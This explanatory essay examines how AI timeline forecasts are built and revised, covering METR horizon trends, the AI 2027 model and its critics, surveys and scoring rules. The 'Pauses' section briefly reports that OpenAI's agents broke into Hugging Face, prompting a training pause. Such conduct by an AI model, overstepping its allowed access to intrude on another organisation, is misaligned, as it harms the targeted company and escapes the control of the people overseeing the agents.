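Data from inside the AI companies now allows a partial check. Naam calculates that Google's AI systems succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks that take about nine minutes. For OpenAI's systems, he gets about 16 minutes after making some adjustments. The task lengths, or horizons, estimated from the Epoch index are 33 to 41 times as long. If performance on real work improved as fast as the test results, doubling every 131 days, a 33-fold gap would delay a threshold by about five doublings, or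 660 days. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did, in which case the delay has no fixed length.

OpenAI's figures show faster progress at lower success rates. Its November update, *Research acceleration*, reports that agents' success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length of task they could do with at least 23% success more than doubled in seven months. This is compatible with both METR's recent rates and Naam's slower growth at 80% success, since reliability can lag behind occasional success. A forecast has to state whether it depends on reliable or occasional success. Success also varied widely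 by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

### Pauses

The curves so far leave out companies' decisions to slow down, and in 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training on purpose. Its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, and in August it announced a two-week pause in part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. OpenAI writes in *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. In September it paused training of its latest models, according to the Associated Press, and Reuters reported that it had shelved an October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on all the leading companies to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, The Indian Express reports,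 while Huang and President Trump did not.

Pauses as short as these are hard to see in the data. If all progress stopped for two weeks, a horizon that doubles every 131 days would end up about 7% shorter than it would have been. That difference is small compared with the 95% range for Opus 4.6, which spans a factor of 12. Progress also doesn't have to stop when one company pauses, because its researchers can carry on with other work and a rival may set the next record on schedule.

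A longer, general pause would distort a forecast more than its length suggests. Suppose growth stops everywhere for six months and then resumes at one doubling every 131 days. The true threshold date slips by six months. But a forecaster who measures growth over two years that include the pause will get a doubling time of about 175 days. Over the seven doublings to a working year, that adds an error of about 300 days to the predicted wait. The forecaster can avoid this error by leaving the pause out of the calculation, but only if they know that it happened and when it ended, and expect no more pauses.

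Withheld releases also distort the record. METR's public trend uses release dates, so when a company withholds a model, measured progress slows even if actual progress does not. If the company later releases that model or a better one, measured progress jumps. METR found that Anthropic had completed three unreleased models between July and October 2026, and including such models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9. Someone with only the public record could not have included these models or known how many were missing.

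## How published forecasts state their uncertainty and how their dates have moved

METR's data support several doubling times, and nobody knows which will last. A forecaster can give each doubling time a probability and combine the resulting dates into a single distribution, which statisticians call a mixture.

In the example of a 2,000-hour time horizon, the fastest growth rate reached that horizon in December 2027 (617 days from April 2026) and the slowest in December 2029 (1,369 days). Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives each of these rates a 35% chance and leaves 30% for the possibility that growth levels off before the horizon reaches 2,000 hours. The median is the date by which the total probability reaches 50%. The total is 35% by December 2027 and 70% by December 2029, so the median is December 2029. If new evidence leads the forecaster to move 16 percentage points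 from the slow rate to the fast one, the total by December 2027 becomes 51%, and the median moves two years earlier. If the forecaster instead moves 21 points from the slow rate to "never", the total by December 2029 is only 49%, and the forecast has no median date.

The jump is large partly because this forecast puts no probability between its two dates. If the forecast had a standard deviation of six months around the fast date and a year around the slow one, shifting the same 16 percentage points would move the median by 13 months, from November 2029 to October 2028. As a rule of thumb, the median moves by the probability that crosses it divided by the probability per year nearby. A forecaster who gives about 5% to each year around the median will move it by about two years if they shift 10 percentage points from one side of it to the other.

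The average date is not useful here, because a 30% chance of "never" makes it infinite. Averaging only the cases in which the horizon reaches the threshold gives December 2028, when neither curve crosses it. A median alone also leaves out how the probability is spread across dates. Someone who gave 5% to the fast rate, 90% to the slow rate and 5% to "never" would have the same median of December 2029, but would give a 5% chance of a crossing by the end of 2027 instead of 35%.

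### The AI 2027 timelines model

Published forecasts use more curves and more uncertain numbers, but they work in much the same way. A well-known example is the model behind AI 2027, a story published in April 2025 in which AI becomes superintelligent during 2027. It comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group headed by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when a company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but 30 times faster and cheaply enough to run in large numbers.

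Their simpler method extends METR's trend from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Doublings may all take the same time, or each may take 10% less or 10% more time than the one before. The main argument for doublings getting faster was that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks seems to require fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks.

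The table shows how long each shape takes to reach the two forecasters' central thresholds, before accounting for the rest of the model. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of 250 hours (a month and a half of work), and Lifland thought it would need 20,000 hours (ten working years).

| Each doubling takes | Lifland's weight | Jurkovic's weight | Months to 250 hours | Months to 20,000 hours |
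| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The same time | 45% | 50% | 45 | 73 |
| 10% less | 45% | 40% | 29 | 37 |
| 10% more | 10% | 10% | 71 | 168 |

The two thresholds for a superhuman coder differ by a factor of 80. That moves the forecast date by 28 months if every doubling takes the same time, but by only eight if each doubling is shorter than the last, because that curve goes to infinity after 45 months. The choice of curve therefore affects the date more than the disagreement about what a superhuman coder needs.

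The full model adds time for making the AI fast and cheap, and speeds up progress as AI starts to help with research. To produce a distribution, a computer picks a shape according to the weights, draws each uncertain number from its range and works out a date, then repeats this thousands of times. Lifland could honestly have quoted any of several dates. With his numbers, the median was August 2027, the mode (the most likely single year) was 2026, and 80% of the dates fell between October 2025 and 2039. Running the model once with every number at its median gave January 2027 with shrinking doublings and September 2028 without them. Lifland's own forecast had a median of 2030, because he expected the model to contain mistakes he hadn't found.

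The AI 2027 story had to use one date, which roughly followed Kokotajlo's median when he and his co-authors started writing, according to the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). By publication his median had moved to 2028, though 2027 was still about the most likely year for all the authors. In the LessWrong discussion *Comments on AI 2027*, a critic pointed out that if the authors' medians were right, the public would see the warning fail just before it was needed. A defender replied that every author gave 2027 at least a 20% chance, and that it isn't clear whether a story should use the mode or the median.

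The press later mixed up the same statistics. When the group published a new model, the Guardian and other newspapers compared its output at median settings with the old mode, which made the group's change of mind look bigger than it was, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The newspapers also attributed the result to Kokotajlo, although it came from Lifland's settings.

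### titotal's critique and the reply

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym, is the most detailed criticism. Its main objection is to the shrinking doublings, the assumption that each doubling takes less time than the last. The blow-up date depends only on the first doubling time and the rate of shrinkage, so it stays the same however weak today's AI is. A Reddit user had tested this by starting the model from a horizon of 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes. That adds 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. Yet the most likely date was still in 2026, and the median was 2035. Lifland's answer is that anyone who starts from a shorter horizon should also give shrinking doublings a lower probability. That is reasonable, but it means that a sensible date depends on the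 forecaster's judgment rather than on the equation.

titotal then fitted two accelerating curves to METR's data, each with three parameters. Both fitted about equally well, and better than the curves in the model. One reached infinity by 2030, when the other had a horizon of only a few months. titotal also ran the model backwards, which is a simple hindcast. It implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic himself thought that AI tools had sped up the research by only 3% to 30%.

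Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a second method, which starts from the date at which AI masters a set of research tasks called RE-Bench and adds time for everything else that a superhuman coder must be able to do. In their write-up, they fit a logistic curve to past RE-Bench scores, but titotal found that the simulation instead used ranges that each forecaster had chosen. Lifland said the fit had only informed those ranges. The median dates therefore varied, with 2027 for Jurkovic, 2028 for Lifland and 2032 for a group of professional forecasters.

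Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed with several of the criticisms and paid titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. They still thought a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility, and they challenged critics to build a better model. They argued mainly that leaving out important influences on AI progress because there is little data on them would be a worse error than guessing. Lifland added that his revised model still gave 2027 more than a 10% chance even without any inherent shrinking.

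According to *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, much of the dispute is about how closely a model has to match past data, and titotal sometimes demands too close a match. *The practical value of flawed models* is another response to titotal, by someone who had tried out the code and set the chance that doubling times would shrink to about zero because the assumption looked suspicious. Others doubted that a flawed model is always better than none. One commenter offered as a counterexample the economist Paul Samuelson's forecast that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one.

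The later revisions support titotal's argument about the date more than the one about the possibility. In May 2025 Lifland changed the model, partly to account for software improvements becoming harder to find. The medians moved from August 2027 to February 2029 for the first method and from December 2028 to March 2030 for the second. The upper end of the second method's 80% range moved to 2095. In December the group disclosed a programming error that had made the second method's median about nine months too early. None of these changes came from new evidence about AI. However, the new medians were well inside the original ranges, so readers who had paid attention to those ranges had less reason to be surprised.

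### A later model, and later dates

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both methods with a single model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), that follows AI from automating code to automating research and then to superintelligence. The model still uses METR's horizons to estimate when AI can do all of a company's coding, but it includes the computing power needed for experiments and assumes that AI's early help speeds up research much less. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from the smaller effect of AI's help, and about one each from computing for experiments, slower growth in computing and staff, and new estimates of other numbers. The group says that better modelling changed its views more than new evidence did.

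Lifland again adjusted the output by hand. For an "automated coder", which could replace a company's whole coding staff, he gave a 10% chance by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The late tail is long, with the median five years after the 10% date and more than fifty before the 90% date. The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should narrow the range on average, but that evidence of slower progress could widen it by spreading the remaining probability over more years.

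The forecast date still depended heavily on the shape of the curve. In Kokotajlo's version, replacing accelerating growth in horizons with plain exponential growth moved the date for the automated coder five years later, to 2034. Exponential growth at the faster recent rate, with a doubling about every four months, brought the date forward again to 2030.

The table shows how the two men's median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI) have changed. By AGI they mean an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They converted some of the older entries from vaguer statements. The dates in the last row were calculated by subtracting a year and a half, the shift in the medians reported in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

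| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 2070 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

Between January 2024 and November 2025, Kokotajlo's date moved three years later and Lifland's three years earlier, although they worked together and saw the same evidence. Both dates moved later during 2025. The podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) describes the same swing among people who follow AI more generally, whose forecast dates moved earlier in early 2025, after the first reasoning models, and later again in the second half of the year.

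Kokotajlo's move from 2070 to 2030 took less than three years and happened before ChatGPT existed. Lifland moved his median earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025. A run like this suggests that each revision was too small. If a forecaster expects to raise a probability next month, the evidence for doing so must already be available, so they should raise it now. (This applies strictly to probabilities and only loosely to medians.)

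### Earlier again in 2026

In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved to mid-2030. METR's new measurements were one reason. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If the horizon doubles every four months, that change of opinion alone brings his forecast forward by about six months.

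In their August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to depend less on horizons. They added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder will arrive, using AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put uplift at 2, the doubling time of uplift minus one at five months, and the uplift needed for an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one would then have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

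Uncertainty about how useful AI already is moves this forecast by more than two and a half years. METR had measured an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though it thought its recruitment of programmers had made these figures too low, and a survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. The forecast puts the arrival of the automated coder in spring 2030 if the starting uplift is 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly a lower bound, and in September 2027 if it is 4.

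Each author then took a weighted mixture of the three methods. The methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But he had guessed the main parameters of each, and all three use the same model of computing power and research. The AI Futures Project concedes that its authors may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. The model gave Halstead a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, but he lowered these to 60% and 80% to allow for things that the model leaves out.

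The latest revision came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report on the speed-up at Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term means that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest, had given such a researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

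Lifland and colleagues start from METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the extra speed. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI alone makes it 1.7 times as fast, a level that AI 2027 had predicted for five months later. But METR's range for the overall speedup is 1.3 to 3, and the same 80% share would put AI's contribution anywhere from 1.24 to 2.6. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that these would change the conclusion.

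Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who says METR's report, with its redacted evidence, "is missing too much". Naam objects that on OpenAI's real research tasks, AI has been falling further behind the AI 2027 scenario. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. He thinks many people are only now making updates they should have made months ago.

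### Surveys and forecasting platforms

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues review the main forecasting methods. They find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers checked and revised it.

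In the largest survey, AI Impacts asks AI researchers to make forecasts assuming that science continues without major disruption. Compute-based models instead estimate how much computing AGI would need and when developers will have it. The table compares how some of the forecast dates have changed.

| Forecast | Event | Earlier date | Later date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | Machines outperform humans at every task | 2060 | 2047 |
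| AI Impacts, 2022 and 2023 | Machines can fully automate all occupations | 2164 | 2116 |
| Metaculus, a forecasting platform | AI passes a stated set of tests | about 50 years away | about 5 years from 2025 |
| Davidson's compute-based model | AGI | 2040 | late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data |

The survey's two dates are hard to reconcile. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that outperform people at every task should be able to do every job. Yet researchers put full automation of occupations 69 years after machines reach that point. Sarma and colleagues explain that full automation also requires businesses to adopt the technology, but the question, as quoted by the AI Futures Project, is only about when occupations become "fully automatable". Answers can also shift by ten to fifteen years depending on whether researchers are asked for the probability of an event by a given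 year or for the year by which it reaches a given probability.

These results make the survey a poor source for an exact date. The 13-year change in the first row is more informative because the question stayed the same. But that change is about as large as the effect of phrasing, and part of it may reflect different people answering. Sarma and colleagues regard agreement between methods as a stronger signal than any single method. Such agreement is some evidence, but the forecasts are not fully independent, because the people who answer surveys, trade on markets and build models all read about the same AI systems.

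Forecasts also assume different conditions. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. Prediction market prices normally include the chance of a pause. If governments stopped AI development tomorrow, traders should expect a later date, but the AI Futures Project's forecast would not change.

### Dates that people gave before

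I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 for greater-than-human intelligence has a few years left. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI on supercomputers by 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040, which lengthened the predicted wait from 22 years to 41.

The dates of two other old forecasts are approaching. Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI by 2029, and since 2001, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has given it a 50% chance by 2028. The AI Futures Project thinks these two forecasts and Moravec's have held up surprisingly well compared with what most of the forecasters' contemporaries would have said. That may be true, but Moravec's first date was wrong, and the other two dates have yet to arrive. People are also more likely to remember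 an old forecast that now looks plausible than one that doesn't.

*How We're Predicting AI — or Failing to* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, found no evidence for the common suspicion that forecasters choose dates that let them live to see the event. It compared the dates of 95 predictions of the arrival of AI, taken from a database of 257, with the forecasters' life expectancies. Many dates fell well before the forecaster's expected death and many well after it. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, had earlier found that a few colleagues who publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers gave dates that matched the years in which they would turn seventy.

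They also found reasons to doubt the forecasts' accuracy, even if forecasters aren't thinking about their own deaths. Forecasters most often put AI 15 to 25 years in the future, and experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

### Stating a forecast so that others can use it

The simplest improvement is to give probabilities for several dates and for "never", and to state the forecast's assumptions. Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional forecasts, which show how the date would change under different policies or levels of investment. From "20% by 2028" alone, a government can't tell whether a limit on computing power would lower the probability to 10%. Hindcasts are also useful. Farmer and Lafond could measure how wrong extrapolation tends to be because they had thousands of past forecasts to check, and titotal's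 backwards run exposed a problem that was not visible in the forecast itself.

Forecasters can also say what evidence would change their minds. In December 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that he thought a slowdown was more likely than not within a year or two, but that he would move to earlier dates if horizons kept growing at their recent pace. He also wrote that an earlier date would be more likely if AI revenue grew fourfold or more in 2026, and a later one if it grew twofold or less. Horizons kept growing, and the following April he moved his date earlier. Sarma and colleagues suggest similar signs for governments to watch for, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, or automating more than half of AI research.

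A plan that works only for one date is risky however good the forecast is. titotal advises people to choose plans that can survive extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that would backfire if they were wrong about AI. Zvi expects much faster progress than titotal but gives similar advice. He rejects plans that need AI to stay below superintelligence throughout 2027 and plans that fail if superintelligence takes longer. Sarma and colleagues note that some preparations can wait longer than others. Help for workers can begin as job losses appear, but securing a dangerous system does little good after someone has stolen it.

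### Can a broad forecast be wrong?

All this advice leads to broad distributions, and critics can object that a broad enough distribution can't be refuted. For example, hardly any outcome would prove Lifland's December forecast wrong, because it gave a 10% chance of an automated coder before mid-2027 and another 10% after 2085.

No single outcome can refute a probability, but it can give the forecaster a good or a bad score. The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If a forecaster really believes the chance is q but states p, they should expect a score of

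q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the probability a forecaster states, and the first is zero only when p equals q, so forecasters expect their best score when they state what they believe. Someone who believes 90% but says 50% to be safe adds 0.16 to their expected score, where lower is better.

The continuous ranked probability score, which Merrill and colleagues used on language models, does the same for a whole distribution of dates. The table gives the scores, in years, of two hypothetical forecasters. One spreads the probability evenly over the next ten years and the other over the next forty.

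| The event happens after | Ten-year forecast | Forty-year forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 0.8 | 9.0 |
| 20 years | 13.3 | 3.3 |

The broad forecast costs its author a lot if the narrow one was right, and protects them if it wasn't. Vagueness therefore has a price. (If the event never happens, the score grows without limit, so the forecasters have to agree on a date at which to stop counting.)

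Scoring is harder in practice because the event happens at most once and may be decades away. Forecasts with earlier deadlines help only a little. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave a 9% chance of things "going crazy" by the end of 2026. If that doesn't happen, his Brier score will be 0.0081, and someone who said 1% will get 0.0001. That difference is too small to show who forecast better, even if they could agree on what counts as "going crazy".

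Forecasters can get more evidence by making many smaller predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked the numbers in their scenario and found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gave 75%. By August their estimate was 70% to 90%, but they had dropped some of the older predictions by then. They calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace.

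The forecasters deserve credit for publishing predictions specific enough to check. But they graded their own work, and the result changed by ten percentage points depending on which average they used. Measuring the pace of progress also doesn't test whether they stated their uncertainty accurately. That would require collecting many of their 80% ranges and checking whether about 80% contained the outcome. Sarma and colleagues say the field of AGI forecasting still has too few resolved forecasts for such a check, and recommend that people independent of the forecasters and the AI companies carry it out.
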